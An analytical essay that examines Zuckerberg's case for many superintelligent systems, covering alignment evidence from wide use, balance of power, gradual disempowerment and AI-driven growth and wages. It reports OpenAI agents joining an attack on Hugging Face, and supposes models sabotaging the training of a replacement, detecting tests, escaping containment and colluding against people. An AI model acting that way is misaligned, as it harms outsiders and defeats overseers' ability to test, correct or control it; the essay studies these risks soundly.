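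Wide use is a powerful test for faults that users would notice and report. Suppose 2 billion people each give their agents ten tasks a day. That is 7.3 trillion tasks a year, far more than any lab could try. If an agent insulted its user once in every billion tasks, it would happen about 20 times a day, and the company would soon hear about it. A year without a complaint would be excellent evidence that such a fault was absent or very rare.

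However, users can't report problems they never see. Suppose a shopping agent favors sellers who pay its maker, so that people spend 2 percent more than they need to. If a billion people each spend $1,000 a year through it, they lose about $20 each, or about $20 billion in total. Each purchase would look sensible because nobody would see the cheaper offers the agent passed over, so people would go on recommending it to their friends. By Zuckerberg's test, the agent would be aligned, even though it was working against all its users. An auditor could find the fault by comparing a sample of purchases with the best prices available, but that would test the agent's behavior rather than its popularity.

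This worry is plausible for a company that earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. In 2018 Facebook, as Meta was then called, admitted that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica might have improperly obtained data on up to 87 million people. Hardly any of Facebook's more than 2 billion users at the time could have noticed.

A fault may also appear only in rare situations where the stakes are very high. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in ordinary use but would sabotage the work if a lab asked it to help train a replacement with different goals. Only a few labs would ever give it that job, so users could complete all 7.3 trillion tasks without triggering the fault.

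Suppose an expert initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model has this fault. A faulty model and a sound one would both behave perfectly for users, so the estimate should still be 10 percent after a year of good behavior, even if billions of people have adopted the model. To learn more, the lab would have to recreate the rare situation without the model detecting the test, and the study by Apollo and OpenAI shows how hard that is.

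If the situation came up in ordinary use, say once in a billion tasks, it would occur about 20 times a day, and users might discover the fault almost at once. Early discovery would help if the damage were small. But if the first failure could shut down a power grid or let the model copy itself beyond anyone's control, people would learn about the fault too late to prevent the harm.

GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to a real counterexample. It was OpenAI's most advanced public model when some of its agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Customers had apparently seen nothing like that, because they used Sol with protections that the tests left out. Their experience was evidence that Sol was fairly safe with those protections and in the jobs they gave it, but it provided very little evidence of what Sol would do without the protections.

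Zuckerberg writes that a self-improving AI system is "by definition" pursuing its own goals. Such a system would run inside a lab, using a large share of the lab's computing power, and the public would not use it. So even if billions of people were right to trust their personal agents, that would not be evidence about the system most likely to escape control.

He does see part of the danger. He considers it most dangerous for labs to train powerful models and keep them to themselves, and an unreleased model did lead the Hugging Face attack. But releasing every model wouldn't have prevented the attack, because a lab has to test a model before it knows whether releasing it is safe. Toner's proposal fits the problem better. She wants companies to run their pre-release safety tests regularly, perhaps every three months, on the best models they use internally.

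### How to tell whether safety is keeping pace

More safety staff, longer reports and larger budgets are easy to announce, but they don't show that safety is keeping up with what the models can do. These questions are more useful, because the answers could turn out badly for the companies:

| Question | Answer so far | What would be reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices first when a model misbehaves? | Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were behind it | The lab stops the model before outsiders are harmed |
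| Do unreleased models get as much protection as products? | Not in July, though OpenAI has since required more monitoring | Outsiders confirm that they do, at every leading lab |
| Can people follow the model's reasoning? | Less well with Astra than with Sol | The next model is at least as easy to follow |
| Does good behavior continue when the model can't tell it is in a test? | Doubtful since the 2025 study | Similar results in tests that the model doesn't recognize |
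| Can outsiders find out what caused an incident? | They could study the agents' behavior, but not OpenAI's safeguards | Investigators can examine training, safeguards and decisions |

The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave, whether the behavior appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the real cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months. The public record of the Hugging Face incident lacks evidence of whether anyone kept the tests running because a competitor was close, and an investigation could look for that too.

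Counts of incidents can be misleading. If companies report twice as many next year, their models may be getting worse, or the companies may be getting better at catching incidents and more willing to admit them. How serious the worst incident was and how long it took to discover are better guides. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to fix this. If a lab takes a week to notice an escape, the danger grows with each new generation of models, because a more capable model can do more in that week.

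The effect of racing on safety is easiest to see just before a release, when a safety measure has got worse and a rival is about to launch something new. OpenAI was in roughly that position with Astra, and it chose to release the model with more monitoring. That may have been the right decision, but nobody outside the company could check, because OpenAI hadn't said beforehand how far monitorability could fall before it would hold a model back. If labs published limits like that before they started training, anyone could see whether they kept to them when doing so meant holding back a model.

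## Would several superintelligent systems keep one another in check?

Premise 3 claims that several holders of superintelligence are safer than one and leave all parties better off. The hope is that even if a lab can't be sure its own model is safe, other people's models might restrain it. Zuckerberg argues for the premise mainly with three thought experiments in the essay Meta published.

He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford a much better lawyer than the other. Likewise, one person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, people would use them to secure their systems. A single business with superintelligence would beat all its competitors, while an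 economy full of such businesses would be more dynamic and spread its gains more widely.

Each example compares a world where one party holds superintelligence with a world where everyone does. The more likely outcome is that a few labs and governments run the strongest systems and everyone else uses weaker ones. Zuckerberg doesn't really want equality either, since he writes that defenders must always have more power than the bad actors they keep in check, including more computing power and sometimes better models. That is sensible, but someone then has to decide who counts as a defender, and everyone's safety depends on how those defenders behave.

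He supports his claim that no single system could serve conflicting values with the example of a model that refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. When there are several models, the school can try another. This is a good reason to want a choice of AI, but a weaker reason to want several rival powers, because one authority can leave people free to disagree, as when a country has one legal system and citizens of many religions. It is harder to say what would make an all-powerful authority keep allowing disagreement.

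### What a single holder could do

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. When Soviet hard-liners attempted a coup in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Machines might carry out such an order. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn warn in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that automated security and surveillance could keep a regime in power without the support of the public or even of the wider elite.

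Alignment doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, since a perfectly obedient system would also obey a would-be dictator. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) therefore treats a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by the AI itself. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that an aligned superintelligence could defeat any opposition to its owner, for the same reasons that a misaligned one could defeat humanity. A reader objected that this assumes one actor gains uncontested control before anyone else can respond.

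Another post on the forum, *AI centralization and the One Ring*, notes that few of us would trust any one person with absolute power. It argues that society still mostly works because people with roughly similar amounts of power influence and depend on one another. Someone who no longer needed anybody would be free of that pressure, so even a decent person might get worse.

The possibility that several systems would keep one another in check is the best argument for having many holders of superintelligence, and it doesn't depend on Zuckerberg's examples. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centers and the chip supply chain to be spread across democratic countries, and many parties to keep access to the best models. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* very tentatively concludes that merging the West's projects into one would do more harm than good, because it would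 risk concentrating power.

### Would the holders have any reason to fight?

Several holders of superintelligence could still destroy one another. In his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources. He argued that fighting over them would make little sense, since everyone could become far richer by cooperating.

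Suppose two actors each hold half of all resources, and each values every doubling of its own holdings equally. The value of a gain is then the logarithm of the ratio of new holdings to old. When total resources grow, each actor can accept an equal share or try to grab 90 percent. A simple assumption added here to Drexler's model is that an actor that tries and fails keeps only what it has today.

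| Total resources grow | Value of an equal share | Value of taking 90% | Chance of success that makes grabbing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.99 | Above 41% |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.89 | Above 80% |
| 1,000-fold | 6.91 | 7.50 | Above 92% |

If a failed grab also led to a ruinous war, the required chance of success would be even higher. Drexler's essay adds that the logarithm probably overstates greed. Someone living on $100,000 a year would badly want to double that income, but would care much less whether a windfall came to $100 million or $200 million a year.

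Drexler acknowledges that the argument works best if everyone faces one big decision and understands the stakes in advance. In a race, they face many small decisions instead. If each new model is expected to add only another 50 percent, the first row of the table applies every time, and grabbing looks attractive again.

Drexler also admits that some people want power over others, which growth can't supply to everyone, and he assumes that one actor's wealth need not threaten another's security. He says such stability is possible but leaves showing this for elsewhere. If the actor with 90 percent could disarm the one with 10 percent, the smaller actor would have good reason to fight over shares, however rich it had become.

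Even if Drexler is right, his argument supports sharing the gains rather than having many builders. Countries could run one project together and each receive a fixed share of the output. His argument also doesn't support hurrying, since a country that expects to do well when the gains are shared has less reason to build superintelligence first.

### Comparable strength

Several superintelligent systems would keep one another in check only if at least four conditions held. Those who control the systems would need comparable strength, defense would have to keep up with attack, the systems would have to be loyal to different people, and they must not share a goal of their own.

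The 100-fold gain in efficiency that Zuckerberg imagines puts the first condition in doubt, and smaller gains might too. Suppose a system runs on a fraction f of the world's computing capacity and uses it g times as efficiently as everyone else. It matches all the others combined when f × g = 1 − f, which gives f = 1/(1 + g). With a 100-fold gain, the system would need about 1 percent of the world's capacity. It would need about 9 percent with a 10-fold gain and 25 percent with a 3-fold gain.

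Rivals might soon copy the improvement, so it also matters how much the leader can do in the meantime. The next illustration takes Zuckerberg's two-month lead and assumes that everyone improves at the same rate:

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage after a two-month lead |
|---|---|
| Six months | 1.3-fold |
| Month | 4-fold |
| Week | About 400-fold |

At the slowest rate, two rivals acting together could easily outweigh a leader who is two months ahead. With monthly doubling, the leader would equal four such rivals combined, and with weekly doubling it would outweigh hundreds. A balance that holds at today's pace could therefore disappear once AI takes over AI research.

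Winning a war takes more than an advantage in effective computing power. Even a brilliant system needs factories, weapons and electricity, and a government could cut off a lab's power. This is a check on companies if officials notice the danger in time, but much less of one on a government that has its own superintelligence.

Equal strength today also doesn't guarantee equal strength later. If one country's capability doubles every six months and another's every five months, the second will be four times as strong after five years. Rendall and colleagues point out that writers since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the shifts in power it brings, as a cause of war.

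### Where the courtroom example fails

Two rival lawyers keep each other in check under rules that neither wrote, before a judge whose rulings the police will enforce. The example shows how rivals can behave when a stronger authority stands over both. Zuckerberg wants a balance among superintelligent systems that works without such an authority.

To judge between superintelligent systems, people would also have to follow their arguments. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that oversight works today partly because the gaps in ability between institutions are limited, so inspectors can usually understand what they are inspecting. The paper allows that several superintelligent systems with different objectives could check one another in ways that a lone system couldn't, making domination less likely. But people would not control the outcome if, like a judge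 and jury hearing two superintelligent lawyers, they couldn't tell which one was misleading them.

The biggest difference is between attack and defense, and its size depends on the field. People can answer a bad argument with a good one, but releasing a second virus doesn't cure those infected with the first. Computer security falls somewhere in between. Zuckerberg notes that widely used open-source software gets more secure as more people find and fix its faults, and he expects superintelligence eventually to make most code verifiably secure. That is plausible in the long run, but in the meantime many hospitals and factories will keep running old software that nobody has updated.

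Defending against a biological attack means protecting people's bodies as well as computers. In 2020 Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but the public had to wait about eleven months for it. AI would shorten the trials and manufacturing much less than the design, and an attacker doesn't need trials or public consent.

The number of people able to launch an attack can matter more than the quality of the defenses. Suppose ten million people could design a pandemic virus with AI's help, and one of them tries each year. If defenses stop 90 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is still 65 percent. Giving the other 9,999,999 people the same AI helps only if they can use it to stop the virus from spreading.

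Zuckerberg replies that criminals have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, perhaps because there is little money in it. But some attackers have other motives. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s. Those biological attacks failed, at least partly because the cult had a harmless strain of anthrax and lacked skill that an expert AI might have supplied.

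He also promises to adjust the strategy if harmful examples start to appear, which works only if the first examples are small. His best proposal is to control dangerous materials, since watching a limited number of suppliers is easier than watching billions of conversations. But that is ordinary government regulation, which doesn't depend on a balance among superintelligent agents.

Bostrom and colleagues worry about a more extreme case, a doomsday device that is cheap and easy to build once somebody has invented it. Preventing its use might take unprecedented surveillance and agreement among countries. It might even take a singleton, their term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to stop any challenge to its supremacy. They say somebody should be able to stabilize the world in time if failing to coordinate would otherwise end in catastrophe, but they don't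 say the world should create a singleton now.

### Loyal systems and shared faults

A rival's superintelligence can protect you from a rogue system only if it isn't rogue too. Zuckerberg writes that several self-improving systems could check one another if some of them were "somehow benevolent", but admits there may be no way to expect this.

Having several developers could still help a great deal. Suppose five equally strong developers each have an 80 percent chance of making a loyal system. With only one developer, the chance that the world's only superintelligence is disloyal would be 20 percent. With five, if their failures are independent, the chance that most of the systems are disloyal is about 6 percent. But the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 67 percent, and one may be enough for a disaster if attack is easier than defense.

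The systems' failures probably won't be independent, because their developers use similar methods, data and chips. If half of each developer's 20 percent risk came from a flaw that all five shared, the chance of a disloyal majority would rise to about 11 percent. If they shared every flaw, the chance would be 20 percent, the same as with a single developer.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* explains why shared flaws are hard to spot. When similar systems make the same mistake, each confirms the others' conclusions, so a person supervising them sees agreement and assumes nothing is wrong.

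Rival companies' AI models can pick up the same trait without anyone intending it, and this has already happened in a case that did little harm. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a volatile, manipulative character who called itself Sydney. People wrote about Sydney online, and later models learned from what they wrote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few lines of prompting could produce similar behavior in other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1.

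Distillation, which Zuckerberg supports, would make this problem worse. A model that learns from another's outputs may copy some of its faults, so a policy meant to spread power among more companies could leave them with more similar AI. Zuckerberg also wants labs to build models with different values so that the models can check each other. That aim conflicts with his support for distillation unless the labs deliberately keep their systems different.

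Disloyal systems would be most dangerous if they worked together. Similar systems can do this, as OpenAI's agents did in July, though some refused to join in. But Drexler's reasoning applies to AI systems as well as to people. If two superintelligent systems could gain far more from a deal than from fighting, they might divide the world's resources between themselves and leave people out. Competition between them would protect people only if each system had more to gain from siding with people than from making a deal with the other.

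### Five actors over ten years

As an illustration, suppose five actors each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing an irreversible disaster, whether by accident or on purpose. The chance of getting through ten years safely is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61 percent, which leaves about a 39 percent chance of disaster. With a single actor and the same yearly risk, the chance of disaster is just under 10 percent.

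Someone who believes in the balance of power would reject the assumption that each actor's risk is the same however many others there are, and argue that the other four would notice a reckless project and stop it. But for five actors to be as safe as one, this mutual checking would have to prevent four out of every five disasters, cutting each actor's yearly risk from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent.

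They could also argue that a lone holder is more dangerous than any one of the five, because nobody can stop it from becoming a tyrant. If a lone holder carried a 5 percent yearly risk of irreversible disaster, including permanent dictatorship, its ten-year risk would be about 40 percent, almost the same as for the five. The question is then whether absolute power is five times as dangerous as power others can resist. It could easily be five times as likely to lead to a dictator's crimes, but probably not to an accident with a virus.

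### When competition itself is the danger

In that example, competition can end badly even if no actor fails. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells several stories like this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

In the main scenario, companies adopt software that manages staff and makes business decisions. Those that automate fastest grow fastest, so the rest have to follow. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They sell people wonderful goods at very low prices, so nobody can prove harm in court. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people understand what is happening, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies finally use up farmland, drinking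 water and even oxygen, which machines can do without.

Critch then changes the details of the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of falling behind, but the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler soon catches up. Likewise, fixing or shutting down one company wouldn't change where the economy was heading.

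Critch's story depends on failed alignment as well as on competition. If every company's AI truly served its shareholders, it wouldn't deprive them of oxygen. The companies in his story instead follow opaque goals that emerged from training.

A milder version of the problem arises even with loyal AI. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can earn $1 million by polluting, at a cost of $5 million spread evenly over all 1,000. Each company bears only $5,000 of the damage it causes, so a loyal AI would advise its owners to pollute. If every company takes the advice, together they lose $4 billion. Governments deal with this sort of problem by passing laws, so it matters whether people will still have any influence over governments.

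Kulveit and colleagues think several superintelligent systems may not keep one another in check. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today largely because these systems need people to function. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and a public that mostly obeys the law, which gives even dictators a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Harmful ideologies tend to die out when they ruin the communities that hold them.

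AI could weaken each of these restraints without any system disobeying its instructions. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose to one that didn't. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less need to listen to voters. An ideology that AI systems kept spreading could survive even if it did people terrible harm. People might try to protect their economic position through politics, but the most automated companies would have the most money to spend on lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment.

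Losing influence is different from losing the means to live, but one could lead to the other. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that people direct 70 percent of an economy of size 100. The economy then grows 100-fold while their share falls to 2 percent. They now have 200 instead of 70, so they are almost three times as rich. But if the price of land rises in line with the economy, they can afford only about a thirty-fifth as much land as before. They would have plenty of cheap entertainment but might have nowhere to grow food. People could therefore be richer on paper and still lose access to something they need.

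*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled while companies and governments still needed people for important jobs, people would keep some leverage. Institutions can also outlast the conditions that created them. Norway's government has received vast oil revenues since the 1970s and still responds to its voters. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still depends on Norwegian workers, so the case is consistent with the theory. Norway's example suggests that countries should secure people's political rights and their share of the wealth before AI makes them economically unnecessary.

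Nobody can measure how likely gradual disempowerment is, because no society has ever done without human labor. It is still a serious objection to Zuckerberg's argument, because he relies on competition to keep any one company from dominating, and Kulveit and colleagues identify that same competition as what displaces people. Companies could keep one another in balance while all of them moved further from what people want.

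### Does power end up in one place anyway?

Many people who write about superintelligence expect one power to dominate eventually, which would make any balance temporary at best. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft by philosophers at a fellowship program, treats the number of superintelligent systems as an open question. Beren Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a world where one AI controls everything with one where many AIs are in some kind of "stable-ish" equilibrium. It carries a warning that it is highly speculative, which is also true of everyone else's predictions on the subject.

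Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubts that a single dominant power is the natural outcome. He suspects that people find it plausible partly because centralized solutions are easier to imagine. One ruler is easier to picture than thousands of groups bargaining, specializing and forming alliances, though most of history looks like the latter. His suspicion doesn't show that a world of many powers will last, but it is a good reason to ask anyone who says it can't for evidence.

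History offers examples for both sides. In 1648 the Holy Roman Empire contained some 300 states, and around ten countries now share the same land. But the United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up. In the early 1950s the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that by 2000 the world would face human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government, but none of these happened. Two hostile blocs lived with nuclear weapons for decades, and nobody built a shield that could reliably stop a large missile attack.

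People who expect one dominant power can reply that the balance lasted because military technology changed too slowly to upset it. A superintelligence that did a century of research in a few years might develop the missing defence. Ngo's doubts are therefore most convincing if progress stays gradual, which is also when rivals are most likely to remain equal.

A lasting balance may not be pleasant, either. Military historian Bret Devereaux writes in *Collections* (2023) that when nothing restrains states from using force, each has to become an effective predator to avoid becoming prey. Such a system can endure because everyone arms as fast as everyone else. He adds that a sizable group of countries no longer behaves this way, so doing better is possible. But if companies and countries had to keep using most of their superintelligence to watch one another, less would be left for curing diseases.

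### One holder or many?

The choice depends on which danger seems worse, because the two arrangements fail in different ways:

| Danger | One holder | Several holders |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent dictatorship | High, since nobody can remove the holder | Lower worldwide, though each holder may still oppress its own people |
| A disloyal system | The first failure may be the last | Others may contain it, unless they share the fault |
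| Cheap weapons of mass destruction | One authority can police them | Every holder has to prevent them |
| War | High on the way to sole control, low afterwards | A continuing risk |
| Gradual disempowerment | Depends on what the holder wants | Competition pushes everyone towards it |

Even someone who would prefer a wise world government to rival superpowers shouldn't conclude that their own country ought to race for supremacy, because racing could start a war and the winner might not be wise.

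Power can be spread more widely for some purposes than for others. Millions of people could have AI that writes software or gives medical advice while a small number of closely supervised laboratories work with dangerous pathogens. Several countries could have their own advanced AI and still accept common inspectors for the few technologies that could kill everyone. Most countries already accept limits on nuclear weapons while making their own laws. Such an arrangement would keep most of what is valuable in Zuckerberg's proposal without relying on rival systems to stop a plague, but it requires a kind of agreement among governments that he rarely discusses.

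### Who counts as a party?

Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, partly to keep any one of them from gaining too much over the others. This preserved the balance among the three but ended Poland's existence as an independent state for more than a century. Someone who counted only the great powers could have said that the deal left all parties better off.

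The same problem arises if "all parties" means the labs, or the countries that own them. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a wider test: whether each of four actors (people, the state, companies and AI) can effectively check the power of the others. Five labs might balance one another perfectly and still fail this test, because the public could do nothing about any of them.

Giving everyone an AI agent would help, since people could use it to understand contracts, challenge officials and organize. But a user whose agent runs on a company's servers can lose it when they most need it. They would need a legal right to keep using it, and a court that the company had to obey.

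Bostrom and colleagues suggest another way to judge how power could be divided fairly. They think most people would rather be certain of running their own life than take a 10 percent chance of power over ten people and a 90 percent chance of having none. If so, people who don't know whether they will hold power should prefer guaranteed rights for everyone to a balance of power among a few.

More people are exposed to the risk from superintelligence than will own or even use it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the danger without having been asked. They conclude that she should in fairness get a share of the benefits if all goes well. A balance among labs wouldn't give her that share. They also mention artificial minds, which may have interests of their own. If one country protected digital workers from mistreatment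 and another didn't, businesses could move to the second, so competition among many holders of the technology could be worst for those least able to object.

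## Would the wealth be large, and would it reach everyone?

The girl in Azerbaijan can get her share only if superintelligence makes the world much richer (premise 4) and some of the wealth reaches her village (premise 5). Economists have studied both premises, mostly with models of AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical jobs. Such AI would do more than AGI as defined above, but it wouldn't have to be superintelligent.

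### How AI could speed up growth

An economy grows when it adds workers, adds equipment or improves its technology. People take about twenty years to raise and train, but companies could copy AI workers as fast as they could get chips to run them. Some of the copies could do research and improve technology, including AI itself.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the supply of chips for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that each chip can do about ten times as much AI work as the year before. Together, these trends make AI labor grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year.

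More researchers don't bring proportionally more progress, because good ideas get harder to find. Under the formula MacAskill and Moorhouse use, doubling the level of technology takes about nine times as much research effort. But if AI research effort grew fivefold a year after matching human effort, a given set of workers and machines could produce about 50 times as much after a decade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* equates that with more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

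AI research might speed up even more, because its results can be used to do more research. If doubling the research effort makes AI software more than twice as efficient, the same chips can run more than twice as many AI researchers, and each round of progress comes faster than the last. Otherwise progress slows down. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that each doubling of effort has brought between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of efficiency. If that continued after AI took over all the research, and nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

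### What could hold growth back

Something else usually does get in the way. Suppose a consultant spends half her time writing reports and half meeting clients. If AI writes the reports instantly, she can serve twice as many clients, but no more than that, because the meetings take as long as ever. The same arithmetic applies to an economy in which every task is necessary:

| Share of the work that AI makes instant and free | Total output |
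|---|---|
| 2% | Up 2% |
| 50% | 2 times as much |
| 90% | 10 times as much |
| 99% | 100 times as much |

The gains are small until AI can do nearly everything, and then they are enormous. Much of the dispute among economists is about how long it will take to automate the last remaining tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links". They attribute around half of past American growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), but they don't expect AI to cause an explosion in growth soon. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti put the gain in output by 2040 at only 4 percent and say an explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. They warn in their draft that the numbers may change.

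Experiments are one likely weak link. A lab with enough chips for ten large experiments a month could use a million AI researchers to choose better experiments, but it could still run only ten. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests whether research labor can replace computing power. In the version of its model that allows for ever larger experiments, extra labor achieves very little without more chips. But this result depends heavily on how the model represents research, and the data are thin. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that labs may also run short of data, or of people who can judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

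Energy is another constraint. If the stock of chips for running AI grew 2.5-fold a year, after five years it would be almost 100 times as large and would need almost 100 times as much electricity, unless the chips became more efficient. Regulation also takes time. If a drug spends three years in the laboratory and seven in trials and approval, instant discovery would still leave a seven-year wait, though many more drugs could go through the process at once.

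Then there are physical jobs, such as caring for a patient or repairing old plumbing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if machines can never do one essential physical task, people will keep some work even with unlimited computing power. The title refers to the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground.

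Optimists reply that AI can help remove these obstacles by designing chips, power plants and robots. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that growth could accelerate once AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, but argues that the large gains will be delayed until then.

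### How far apart the estimates are

Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in economics, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent in total over ten years. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he deliberately looked no further ahead. He was estimating the effect of AI on a limited set of tasks, so his figure is weak evidence about AI that could do nearly all tasks.

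*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which output grows by about 2 percent a year if automation continues at its old pace, and by 18 percent a year once AI can do everything. At 2 percent an economy doubles in about 35 years, and at 18 percent in about four. The 18 percent is calculated from assumed values, not measured. The formula is (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2, where 0.50 is the yearly output of one unit of capital, 0.04 is people's impatience, 0.10 is wear and tear, and 2 is how strongly people prefer steady spending. If a unit of capital produced only 0.30, growth would be 8 percent.

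In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner.

| Who | Estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Productivity up 0.7% at most over ten years | AI helps with a limited set of tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti | Output up 4% by 2040 | Weak links remain |
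| Jones, fastest case | Growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 | Every task improves as quickly as computer chips have |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% a year after full automation | No shortage of land or minerals |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year by 2040 | Early automation |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology 50 times as productive after a decade | AI research effort grows fivefold a year |

Evidence from 2026 so far supports the weak-links argument. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent, and downloads didn't rise to match. Those figures would make sense if coding were a little over a third of the work of releasing software. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only about 56 percent. This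 comparison is crude, because some of the extra code may have been unnecessary.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

None of this rules out faster growth later. Factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but large productivity gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. The evidence does count against forecasts of rapid change. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has claimed that AI will fully automate most tasks in white-collar jobs within 12 to 18 months. Faster, Please!'s *AI's superintelligence gamble* asks whether he meant that AI would be able to do these tasks or that businesses would be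 using it for them. AI's ability to do the tasks would not show up in output until businesses used it.

So premise 4 is plausible if AI can eventually do almost everything, including physical work, but the size and timing of the gains are very uncertain.

### What happens to wages if AI can do everything

Wealth could reach people in four ways: wages, lower prices, ownership of shares in what produces the wealth, and payments from governments or companies. Wages matter most today, since most people live on them or on a family member's earnings.

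In a standard model of what might happen, output is K^(1/3)(L+A)^(2/3), where K is capital such as factories and machines, L is human labor, and A is AI labor that can replace people perfectly. The economy starts with one unit of capital, one of human labor and no AI. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labor, which here is (2/3)(K/(L+A))^(1/3).

| | Before AI | Capital and total labor both rise tenfold | Total labor rises tenfold, capital stays fixed |
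|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Wage | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Human workers' share of output | 67% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| AI owners' share | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Capital owners' share | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If capital keeps up with AI, each worker has as much equipment as before and earns the same wage. The economy is ten times as large, but all the added output goes to the owners of AI and capital. If capital stays fixed, ten times as many workers compete for the same machines, and the wage falls by 54 percent.

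Better technology could make up for this, because it raises what every worker can produce. With capital fixed, technology would have to become about 2.2 times as productive to restore the original wage. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more progress than that.

Barnett (2025), one of the three Mechanize founders who consider the automation of work inevitable, thinks in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that better technology may well protect wages for many years. In the long run, however, he expects innovation to slow as it approaches physical limits. If productivity grew by just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

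Land and energy would then be the scarce resources, and AI workers could outbid people for them. In the past, when wages fell below the cost of food, the population shrank until wages recovered. But an AI worker needs only electricity and hardware, so wages could stay below what a person needs to eat. In the same Epoch AI article, Barnett guesses that there is a one-in-three chance of wages falling that low within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. These guesses concern only wages, so people with other income could still live well.

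### When some tasks still need people

The result is very different if some essential work still needs people. Suppose half the tasks need machines and half need people, and neither half is much use without the other. A simple formula is output = 2/(1/M + 1/H), where M is machine work and H is human work. If both start at 1, output is 1 and people earn half of it.

If machine work rises tenfold, output rises by 82 percent, but wages more than triple, from 0.50 to 1.65, and people's share of output rises from 50 to 91 percent. Wages rise this much because human work has become scarce relative to machine work. A hairdresser earns far more today than 200 years ago for much the same reason, even though a haircut takes about as long.

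There is therefore a tradeoff between jobs and vast wealth. In the first example, output rose tenfold and wages stayed the same, while in the second, wages tripled but output less than doubled. Anyone who promises both jobs and vast wealth needs to explain how people will remain necessary without limiting output.

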